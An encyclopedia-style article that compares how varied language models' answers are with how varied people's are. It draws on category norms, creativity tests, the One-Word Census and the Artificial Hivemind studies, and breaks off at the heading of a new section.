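# Low behavioral diversity of language models compared with human populations

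## How the diversity of models and of people is compared

Low behavioral diversity is the tendency of language models from different companies to give more similar answers to an open question than a group of people would. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. "Behavior" here means any choice a model makes in its output, such as a word, a survey option, a move in a game or a verdict on a case. The claim is about groups, because a single answer can't be diverse or uniform.

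In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to name a tree in one word, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the replies. Psychologists have long asked people for examples of the same category, and among American undergraduates around 2004, only 31% gave oak as their first answer. Hundreds of trees are familiar and any would be a correct reply, so knowledge of trees does not explain the difference.

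To compare diversity, researchers treat a set of models from different companies as a population, as a survey treats a group of people. They use the spread of people's answers to the same question as the baseline for judging whether the models' spread is small.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to give a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a reply, the surrounding software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers use a random draw because always taking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, and because many requests have more than one good reply. A model asked twice to name a tree can therefore answer "oak" the first time and "maple" the second.

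A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. The network produces a score z for each token, and the probability of token k is proportional to exp(z_k / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives oak 70%, maple 20% and pine 10%. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the three to sum to one, which gives 91%, 7% and 2%. Doubling it takes square roots before rescaling, which gives 52%, 28% and 20%. At a temperature of zero, the model always returns the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates, so if oak ranks first in every model, a high temperature scatters the answers somewhat but every model still favors oak. Outside researchers also have limited control over the setting. For 47 of the 105 models that Parikh tested, requesting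 a temperature of zero did not change the spread of answers.

The probabilities come from training in several stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If asked to name a tree, it may well produce more quiz questions, because pages that contain one such question often continue with others.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the base model more like an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations with answers written by people or other models, and it learns to imitate those answers.

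The next stage is preference optimization, in which people or another model compare candidate answers and training raises the probability of the ones they judge better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to predict these judgments and then uses its scores as a reward, while direct preference optimization trains on the compared pairs without that model.

### Spread within a model, between models and among people

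Within-model spread is how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Between-model spread is how much answers differ from model to model. Either can be large while the other is small. If one model always answers oak and another always answers maple, within-model spread is zero, but the two models never agree. If both models answer oak half the time and maple half the time, each varies as much as two options allow, but their answer distributions are identical. The two cases look the same when the answers are pooled, because both give half oak and half maple.

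Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) borrow an illustration from ecology in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two forests contain the same fifty species in the same numbers, but every small plot in the first holds all fifty, while each plot in the second holds only one. A count over the whole forest gives the same result for both. Ecologists therefore report diversity within plots, between plots and overall, and researchers can do the same for language models by treating each model as a plot.

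For answers that one can write as vectors (lists of numbers), the three quantities fit together exactly:

total variance = mean within-model variance + variance of the model means

With M models that give equally many answers each, the total variance of the answers is V = (1/M) Σ V_m + (1/M) Σ ‖μ_m − μ‖², where V_m is the variance of model m's answers around their own mean μ_m, and μ is the mean of all answers. Each answer's deviation from μ is the sum of its deviation from its model's mean and that mean's deviation from μ. Squaring this sum and averaging over all answers gives the formula. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a model's own mean add up to zero.

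The two-model case provides a check, with oak written as (1, 0) and maple as (0, 1). If one model always answers oak and the other always answers maple, the overall mean is (½, ½) and each model's mean lies at a squared distance of ½ from it, so the total variance of 0.5 is all between models. If both models choose by tossing a coin, the total is still 0.5, but it is all within models. Real data fall between these two extremes. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics, fifty times each, the total variance averaged 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150, a little under half, was between them.

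A person who consults several models gets varied answers if the models differ from one another, even if each model repeats itself, but gains little if every model varies over the same range of answers. One model's fixed habit can differ from those of other models. In Parikh's test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while the usual reply was cheddar.

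A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times because it starts each new conversation without memory of the last. A person would remember their first answer, so studies usually take only one answer from each person. The human baseline therefore combines differences between people with any chance variation in each person's answer.

### Measures of spread

Suppose ten models are each asked to name a tree, and nine of the answers are oak and one is maple. Ten people are asked the same question, and three say oak, two maple, two pine, and one each birch, elm and willow. The share of a group's answers that name tree k is p_k.

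The modal share is the fraction of answers that match the most common answer. It is 0.9 for the models and 0.3 for the people. This is the easiest measure to read, but it doesn't show how the other answers are distributed.

The chance that two answers differ is 1 − Σ p_k². Two draws from the pool both yield tree k with probability p_k², so the sum is the chance of a match. For the models, the chance of a match is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the chance of a difference is 0.18. For the people, the chance of a match is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.20, so the chance of a difference is 0.80. If each tree is written as a vector with a single 1 in its own position, as with oak and maple above, this measure equals the total variance, so the decomposition also holds for one-word answers. The formula allows an answer to be matched with itself. Counting only pairs of different respondents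 raises the two results to 0.20 and 0.89, a correction that matters for ten answers but hardly at all for a thousand.

The effective number of answers is exp(H), the exponential of the entropy H = −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy, so if eight trees each get an eighth of the answers, the effective number is eight. The models' entropy is 0.325 (0.095 for oak plus 0.230 for maple), which gives an effective number of about 1.4. The people's entropy is 1.696, which gives about 5.5.

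Longer answers hardly ever match word for word, so researchers usually compare them using embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. The embedding similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and their distance is one minus that cosine. The mean pairwise cosine distance is the average distance over all pairs of different respondents. In the tree example, 9 of the 45 pairs of models and 40 of the 45 pairs of people gave different trees. If the embedding placed any two different trees 0.4 apart, the average would be 0.08 for the models and 0.36 for the people.

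| Measure | Ten models | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that two answers differ | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance, with different trees 0.4 apart | 0.08 | 0.36 |

All four measures agree here, but they can disagree. A hundred answers split evenly between oak and maple have an effective number of 2.0. If 88 answers are oak and the other 12 each name a different tree, the effective number is 1.9, but the modal share is 0.88 instead of 0.50 and two answers differ only 22% of the time. The effective number alone therefore does not show whether a group has two equally popular answers or one favorite and many rare answers. It also depends on group size, since ten respondents cannot produce more than ten answers, so a small panel of models compared with a large crowd will look less diverse than it is.

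Cosine distance has a different weakness because its scale depends on the embedding. If the trees had been 0.2 apart, both averages would have halved. Two texts on the same topic also have a small distance between them even when they make different points. Researchers disagree about which null comparison to judge a high similarity against, meaning how much similarity to expect without the effect.

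### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between two such numbers supports the claim only if the models and the people were in comparable positions. First, the replies must come from different models, because ten replies from one model measure variation within that model, not variation between individuals as ten people's replies do. Several versions from one company may not be different enough, since they tend to share data and methods. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, collected answers to creativity tests from 22 models but based their main statistical comparison on seven, each from a separate company.

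Each model, like each person, should also contribute one answer. Pooling many replies per model mixes the variation within each model with the variation between models, whereas each person replies only once. Using a model's most frequent answer removes the within-model variation and will usually make the models look more uniform. Picking one of its replies at random matches the human case more closely, because it keeps the element of chance that a person's single reply also has.

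Models and people need the same wording, because small changes can affect the result a lot. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond". In a rerun on 44 of the models with the phrase from the human norms, "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were "diamond". Comparing the gemstone answers with the human ones would have greatly understated how uniform the models were on the question people received.

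Length matters when diversity is measured with embeddings, because longer texts can share more words and phrasings. In one of Wenger and Kenett's tests, which asks for unusual uses of a common object, the models at first gave longer answers than people did. Wenger and Kenett rewrote the instructions until the lengths roughly matched, then repeated the comparison using only one-word answers. The models were still less varied, but the gap in mean cosine distance was 0.14, compared with 0.28 for answers of all lengths. The size of a reported gap can therefore depend on the form of the answers. This doesn't mean that style accounts for half of the original gap, because some of the change may come from the embedding, which handles single words and lists of phrases differently.

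Finally, the human participants should not have used AI. Online participants may paste in a chatbot's reply, which makes the human baseline more like the models and the gap look smaller than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small human pilot but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people, removed 12 who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks, and compared the remaining 102 with participants whom earlier researchers had tested in person before chatbots were common. The newer participants varied more than the older ones on two of the three tests and less on the third, which is not what one would expect if many had relied on a chatbot.

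Even with a clean sample, the comparison depends on which people are asked. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that using a human baseline commits the researcher to a reference population and a notion of human diversity. Students at one university will probably agree with one another more than a sample of the world's adults would, so the same models would look more diverse when compared with the students.

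The oak figures meet some of these conditions. The models and the students both gave single words, and students in 2004 had no chatbot to consult. But the models' 95% figure pools eight replies per model, and the panel contains many sibling models, including sixteen from OpenAI's GPT family. The students also listed as many trees as they could, with only the first entry counted, whereas the models had to name just one. American undergraduates are a narrow group, and a broader one would likely give more varied answers. None of this seems enough to close the gap of 64 percentage points, but it does make the gap's exact size uncertain.

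### Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization

Concern about uniform machine decisions began with hiring and lending software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyzed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with a single crop. In this analogy, uniformity is harmless until something unexpected happens. Computer security researchers had already used the same comparison for machines that share a vulnerability.

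Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that reliance on the same algorithm can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or buy a ranking that is more accurate but identical for every buyer. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgment. This happens because the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire, while an independent ranking would have added a fresh opinion.

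Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, shifted attention from firms to applicants. They broadened monoculture to include systems that are only similar in construction, and defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. Their measure divides the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two employers each reject half of all applicants, both would reject the same quarter by chance; if they reject the same half, the ratio is 2. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with common training data or a common underlying model will produce more homogeneous outcomes. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, while sharing an underlying model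 had mixed effects that depended on how developers had adapted it.

Raghavan has since taken a milder view. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They add that an applicant whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's first choice among those who remain. They give more weight to the loss of information when everyone consults the same source, but do not think it decisive against monoculture in general. Much of their case depends on competition for scarce places, where one firm's hire changes who is left for the next. When thousands of people ask a language model for a name, a plan or an opinion, one person's answer does not prevent another from getting the same one, and nothing in the situation makes the answers differ.

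### Shared errors and shared choices

Most later measurements concern shared errors, in which several models give the same wrong answer to a question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

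Recent papers report similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies have an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions, so this comparison does not meet the conditions above.

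A shared choice is agreement on a question that has no correct answer, or several equally acceptable ones, such as "Name a tree." On exam questions, models may fail together because some questions are hard, and Jo and colleagues found that much of the apparent excess agreement shrinks or disappears once the null comparison allows for difficulty. Difficulty in that sense can't explain agreement on "Name a tree." There is also no answer key from which to calculate how much agreement to expect, so the comparison depends heavily on the human baseline.

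Shared errors and shared choices also have different remedies. A model that learns more law will make fewer legal mistakes, whether or not the remaining ones become less correlated across models. But more knowledge gives it no reason to name maple instead of oak when asked for a tree. Checking answers one at a time can catch a shared error but not a shared choice, because oak is a good answer each time.

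Many practical decisions lie between the two. Bommasani and colleagues note that in hiring there may be no agreed answer to who deserved the job. They suggest counting rejections instead of errors, which makes it possible to measure whether the same people are rejected everywhere without first deciding whether any rejection was wrong.

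## Single-word choices and creativity tests

The most dependable comparisons of models with people use answers of one or a few words, because answers this short leave little room for style. Two respondents who both write "oak" have clearly made the same choice. Wenger and Kenett used creativity tests with such short answers, and Parikh asked for single words in the One-Word Census.

### Three creativity tests

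Wenger and Kenett chose three tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point. They decided against asking for short stories because shared habits of phrasing could make stories look alike whatever they were about.

In the Alternative Uses Task, a participant lists up to ten uses for a common object. Wenger and Kenett used a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and pants. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, an account of the study for general readers, gives doorstop, fly swatter and kindling as possible uses for a book. In Forward Flow, a participant starts from a given word and keeps writing the word that the previous one brings to mind, for up to twenty words. Duke's example is fire, candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee. In the Divergent Association Task, a participant writes ten nouns that differ from one another as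 much as possible in meaning.

The main comparison was between 102 people, recruited through the survey site Prolific, and seven models: AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, Google's Gemini 1.5, Cohere's Command R Plus, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-3 medium. All seven date from 2024, so they are several generations behind current models.

Wenger and Kenett measured the individual originality of each participant's answers and the spread of answers within a group. For the Alternative Uses Task, individual originality is the distance between the embedding of the object's name and the embeddings of the words in the answer, with common words counting for less. For the other two tests, it is the average distance between the words on the participant's own list. To measure a group's spread, they joined all of a participant's answers to a prompt into one text, embedded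 it, and took its cosine distance from the text of every other participant in the group.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models and people scored almost the same on individual originality in the Alternative Uses Task, where the models led by a tenth of a standard deviation. The models led by 0.77 standard deviations on the Divergent Association Task, just under the usual threshold for a large effect, and the people led on Forward Flow. The people varied more than the models on all three tests, and these differences in spread were much larger, from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

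A model can score well on originality and still add little variety to a group, because originality scores are based on comparing its answers with the prompt or with one another, never with another participant's. A list of ten unrelated words scores well on the Divergent Association Task even if every other model has written the same ten. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports that GPT-4-turbo repeated itself across its word sets for this test, including "ocean" in more than 90% of them. Wenger and Kenett compared different models and found that, on every test, the models' answers had far more words in common than people's answers did.

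For the Alternative Uses Task, Wenger and Kenett asked people for "creative uses" but asked the models only for "uses", which may have led the models to give more ordinary answers. Even with a standing instruction to be as creative as possible, though, the models' answers varied much less than people's. The other two tests used nearly the same wording for both groups, so the difference in wording cannot explain those results.

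Those two tests also allow only single words, so phrasing can't explain the models' lower diversity. The Alternative Uses Task allows phrases, but when only one-word uses were counted, the mean distance was still 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations.

The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁷⁰, deserve less weight than these effect sizes because the t-test that Wenger and Kenett used treats pairs of models as independent. Seven models form only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model would shift six distances at once.

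They also checked whether models from different companies differ more than models from the same company. Across ten objects, the average distance was 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama and 0.445 between the seven models from separate companies. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, in this test, switching from one company's model to another's added about as little variety as switching between versions of Llama.

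These figures come from the January 2025 preprint. The version published in PNAS Nexus, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. Newer models do not seem to have become more different from one another. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that the distance between different companies' models on the Alternative Uses Task fell from about 0.50 for 2023 releases to below 0.40 for the latest ones.

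### The One-Word Census

Parikh compared the answers without embeddings. The census has 96 prompts, of which 95 have the form "Name a tree" and cover categories from colors and cheeses to virtues and car brands. The last is "Pick a word." Each model answered every prompt eight times in one word. A program removed capitals and punctuation and merged plurals and spelling variants. Two answers then counted as the same only if they were the same word. The census produced 78,348 valid answers.

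A pilot had shown why it was worth restricting the models to one-word answers, which could be compared by exact matching. When the models answered freely, Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, was the clearest outlier on an embedding measure, but inspection showed that its answers stood out for their length and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie was in the more conventional half of the panel.

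The one-word limit could itself have created agreement, so Parikh also ran the prompts without it and took the first answer in each reply. Oak's share rose from 94% to 95%, and rose's fell from 93% to 85%. Names of people are an exception. Picasso was the most common painter under the limit, but in free replies the models most often chose Vincent van Gogh, whose name does not fit in one word.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Sahara accounted for 99% of replies for deserts, quartz for 98% for minerals, and hammer for 95% for tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. The top answer's share was lowest for virtues (honesty, 23%) and reptiles (27%).

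Some of this is unsurprising, because one desert is much more famous than the rest. "Pick a word" has no such obvious answer, yet 372 of the 816 replies (46%) were "serendipity". "Apple" came second with 44, and the panel produced only 122 different words. Small or unusual models do not explain the result, because the share of "serendipity" was 49% among the 87 models from major laboratories and 28% among the other 18, which are mostly small open models and models that hobbyists have tuned to play characters.

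### Answer-choice surprisal

To score individual models, Parikh defined answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answer is, given what all the other models said. Suppose the other models gave N answers to a prompt, and n of them match answer a. Then

s(a) = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

where V is the number of different answers that the whole panel gave. Adding 1 above and V below keeps the value finite when no other model gave the answer. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the answer is half as likely.

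Suppose a model answers "serendipity" all eight times. The other models gave 808 answers, 364 of them "serendipity", and V is 122, so the surprisal of each answer is −log₂((364 + 1)/(808 + 122)), or about 1.35 bits. An answer of "apple" matches 43 of the other models' answers and scores −log₂(44/930), or 4.40 bits. A word that no other model chose scores −log₂(1/930), or 9.86 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories.

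The scores range from 1.00 bits for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, with every other model below 3.7. Most of the major companies' assistants score low, while lightly trained models and those tuned to play characters tend to score high.

A high score can come from a steady habit or from random variation. Claude Fable 5 named mango as its fruit eight times out of eight, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, while most models said apple. WizardLM-2, an older community model, gave varied answers and scored 3.04 bits. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, WizardLM-2's score fell to 0.94, the lowest in the panel. Its most likely answers were thus as conventional as any model's, and its variety came from random sampling.

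### Word frequency and shared second choices

The models' agreement does not come simply from favoring the most common word in text. Parikh compared their answers with a frequency list built from several large text collections. The panel's top answer was the most common of the words given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92%. "Serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency among the 122 words that the models picked.

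Parikh also calculated that if models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the panel's top answer would average 12% of replies. The observed average was 63%. More common words tended to get more answers within a category (the mean rank correlation was 0.30), but frequency does not explain which word came first or how large its lead was.

The test uses word frequencies from text of all kinds, so it can't rule out that "carrot" is the most common word in passages that give an example of a vegetable. Training partly explains the shared answers. In Parikh's tests on open models, the largest shift toward them came during supervised fine-tuning.

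When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same alternative. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. Carrot and broccoli together made up nearly 99% of the vegetable answers. Ruling out the obvious answer therefore adds little variety. Even when asked for an unusual fruit, models mostly named durian or rambutan.

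Models differ in how popular their alternatives to the top answer are. When Claude Opus 4.5 departed from the top answer, 82% of the different words it used were the panel's second or third choice, compared with 18% for Phi-4. Related models also share some of their rarer answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 matched a relative most closely, compared with about 43 in simulations that replaced each answer with one of similar popularity. The differences between models are therefore partly differences between model families, which reduces the variety that a large panel can add.

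### How the census compares with people

Parikh could compare the models with published category norms for 20 of the categories. These norms are the same records of American undergraduates' answers that gave the 31% figure for oak. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students' first answers.

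Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories for which the full distribution of human answers was available. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. The size of the panel doesn't explain this difference, since 105 votes could have been spread over far more than nine answers. Counting only each model's most frequent answer probably makes 2.2 somewhat too low, but the models were also about twice as concentrated as the students in the pooled replies.

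The models almost always give answers that people also give. In the one-vote comparison, 92% of the votes went to a word that at least one student had written. But the models' most common answer matched the students' in only 5 of the 14 categories. The models also almost never gave some answers that are popular with people. For example, 14% of the students wrote orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model replies.

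The students listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, while the models named only one, but this difference probably matters little. In *Category Exemplars Normed in Canada*, Kantner and Lindsay (2014) asked University of Victoria students for only four members of each category, and cited earlier evidence that such changes in procedure hardly affect the norms. For each category, they compared the share of students in each of the two countries who gave the top Canadian answer first. The shares correlated at 0.74, or at 0.88 when the category "countries" was excluded.

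The narrow student sample is a bigger concern, because the most common answers change with place and time. Kantner and Lindsay found that the ten trees Canadians named most often differed in rank from the American list by four places on average, excluding two that were missing from it. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) notes that the dances Americans named most often were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, but ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004.

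Age and education may also affect people's answers. In *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 1,011 adults aged 18 to 85, partly because samples of young university students may not represent the wider population. How often participants named each bird correlated at only 0.43 with British norms, compared with 0.92 for precious stones.

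Such shifts limit what can be concluded from the finding that models and students share a favorite in only 5 of 14 categories, since students from another decade or country might have matched the models more or less often. They affect the finding about concentration less. Combining groups with different favorites lowers the share of the top answer, so a broader human sample would probably widen the gap between models and people.

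The choice of categories, however, may exaggerate the gap between models and people. The norms mostly cover everyday categories with an obvious typical member, where the models agree most. The models' top share averages 69% in these 20 categories, compared with a median of 58% across all 96. The comparison includes no human answers for virtues, where the models agreed least, so the gap there could be much smaller.

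In two of the 20 categories, the models' answers were less concentrated than the students'. The difference was negligible for occupations, where 33% of the students and 32% of the model replies chose doctor, but large for countries. The United States was the first answer of 66% of the students, but the models named it only twice in 820 replies. They spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others, and no country got more than 31% of the replies.

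The students were naming the country they lived in, which was the same for nearly all of them. Kantner and Lindsay saw the same habit with universities, as their students' top answer was the University of Victoria. The students' agreement therefore depends on recruitment within a single country, whereas a language model has no home country to name. If people everywhere named their own country, the top answer in a worldwide sample would have a smaller share than it has among the models, because every country has less than a fifth of the world's population.

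## Longer open-ended answers, and whether models are growing more alike

Most requests to a chatbot call for an answer longer than one word. Different models' longer answers have high embedding similarity, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the models having the same ideas and how much from answering the same question.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that different models converge on the same ideas even when a prompt allows almost any answer. They selected 26,070 prompts with many acceptable answers from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and named the set Infinity-Chat. More than half of the prompts are requests for creative writing, and others are requests for ideas, explanations or speculation.

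They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these prompts and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the prompt asked for a description of a line of iPhone cases, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

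Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and found that the 50 most similar to one another came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from a single model.

The best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." A two-dimensional plot of the answers showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues first described these as "two primary clusters", but the caption now uses the more cautious "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection".

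For scale, they also measured the similarity of randomly paired answers to different prompts, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. They now add that this is not a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt. The study has no human baseline because people rated the models' answers but did not write any of their own.

### A stricter null comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that responses to unrelated prompts are a poor baseline. When they repeated the measurement, the median similarity was about 0.11, and only one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8. An unrelated pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary, whoever writes them, so they will score much higher than such a pair even if their ideas differ. The original comparison therefore shows only that the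 models stay on topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, and grouped them by idea in two ways. For 50 prompts, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers' embeddings. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each to one core idea, without using embeddings.

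| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | under 1% | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and same model, from Jiang and colleagues | not given | 81% | 61% |

Two different ideas thus typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities between pairs of models ranging from 0.71, which is within that range, to 0.82, which is only about 0.1 above it. The 0.82 had looked much higher when compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that unrelated answers score.

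Part of the effect remains. In the last row, 61% of pairs are above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share for answers in different clusters and 3.1 times the share for answers with different labels. But each of these pairs came from a single model answering the same prompt repeatedly, using min-p, a sampling method its inventors presented as a way to increase variety. The excess is direct evidence that each model repeats its ideas, though it only indirectly supports the claim that models from different companies have the same ones.

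The stricter comparison could also hide some convergence, because models wrote all of the answers in it. If models share a style when writing about a given topic, even their different ideas will look similar, which raises the expected level of similarity. Style hardly matters across unrelated prompts, where two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for answers from two different models. It might matter more within a topic, but testing this would require answers written by people.

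The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. A random draw of 50 answers from the pool would include about 22 of the 25 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. But nobody knows how many of 25 independent writers would appear among their own 50 most similar answers.

### One metaphor instead of two

To check the two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Fable 5 then labeled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because 132 answers contained several metaphors. Of the 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

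The original models were even more uniform. Of their 2,150 answers in the shared data, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The plot was misleading because two dimensions leave out most of the differences between texts. In the new data, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, and clustering in 128 dimensions found 22 to 41 groups per topic.

The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the models still don't look diverse, because one metaphor dominates and the many others are rare. This result comes from labels for the content of each answer, so the dispute over embedding similarity does not affect it.

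Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, though, time had the least variety within each model. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify.

The river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models' answers alone are not enough to tell whether models are narrower than people. If 80% of people would choose the river too, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if only 20% would, the models are far narrower.

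### Human answers in thirteen languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had answered the same prompts. The researchers chose 390 open-ended prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chatbots. Each prompt had about three human answers. Then 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered each prompt 50 times.

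The average similarity was 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight pairs each included one of two very small models that produced incoherent text in some languages.

The difference is not due to comparing models from the same developer. Davey and colleagues used five model families from separate developers, and even the two least similar families scored 0.717, still above the human figure.

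Having only three human answers per prompt makes each prompt's similarity estimate noisy, but it doesn't bias the average, because the expected similarity of two people's answers doesn't depend on how many people reply. Averaging over 390 prompts removes much of the noise. The result for any one language is noisier because it depends on only about 90 human answers.

The result was reversed in Basque, where the people's answers were more alike than the models'. Basque was one of the three languages that the models translated into worst, and garbled text lowers similarity without adding ideas. Volunteers wrote the prompts separately in each language, so the Basque prompts may also have invited more uniform human answers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the models' Basque answers contained more varied ideas than the people's.

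Davey and colleagues also found that, among the other languages, the better a model translated into a language, the more similar its repeated answers were to one another, compared with answers from different people. They do not claim that better language skills cause this similarity, because they only observed existing models.

The main weakness of the comparison between models and people is that the models' answers were much longer, averaging 2,337 characters against 585 for the human ones, and longer texts on one topic can overlap more. Davey and colleagues checked their results with two other embedding models, with a count of shared four-character sequences, and with every answer cut to 500 characters. The gap remained each time, but these checks covered only within-model spread. Davey and colleagues computed the between-model gap with just one embedding model and full-length answers.

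The gap between models was also smaller, at 0.093, than the gap of 0.200 for repeated answers from one model. With one of the other embedding models, the within-model gap shrank to 0.143. If the between-model gap shrank in proportion, it would be about 0.07. A proper test needs new answers of human length, because for 63% of model-prompt combinations, none of the 50 answers was that short.

In the best available human comparison for longer text, models are again less diverse than people, but the difference is smaller and less certain than for single words. The comparison also includes no closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which many people use.

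### Similar things in different words

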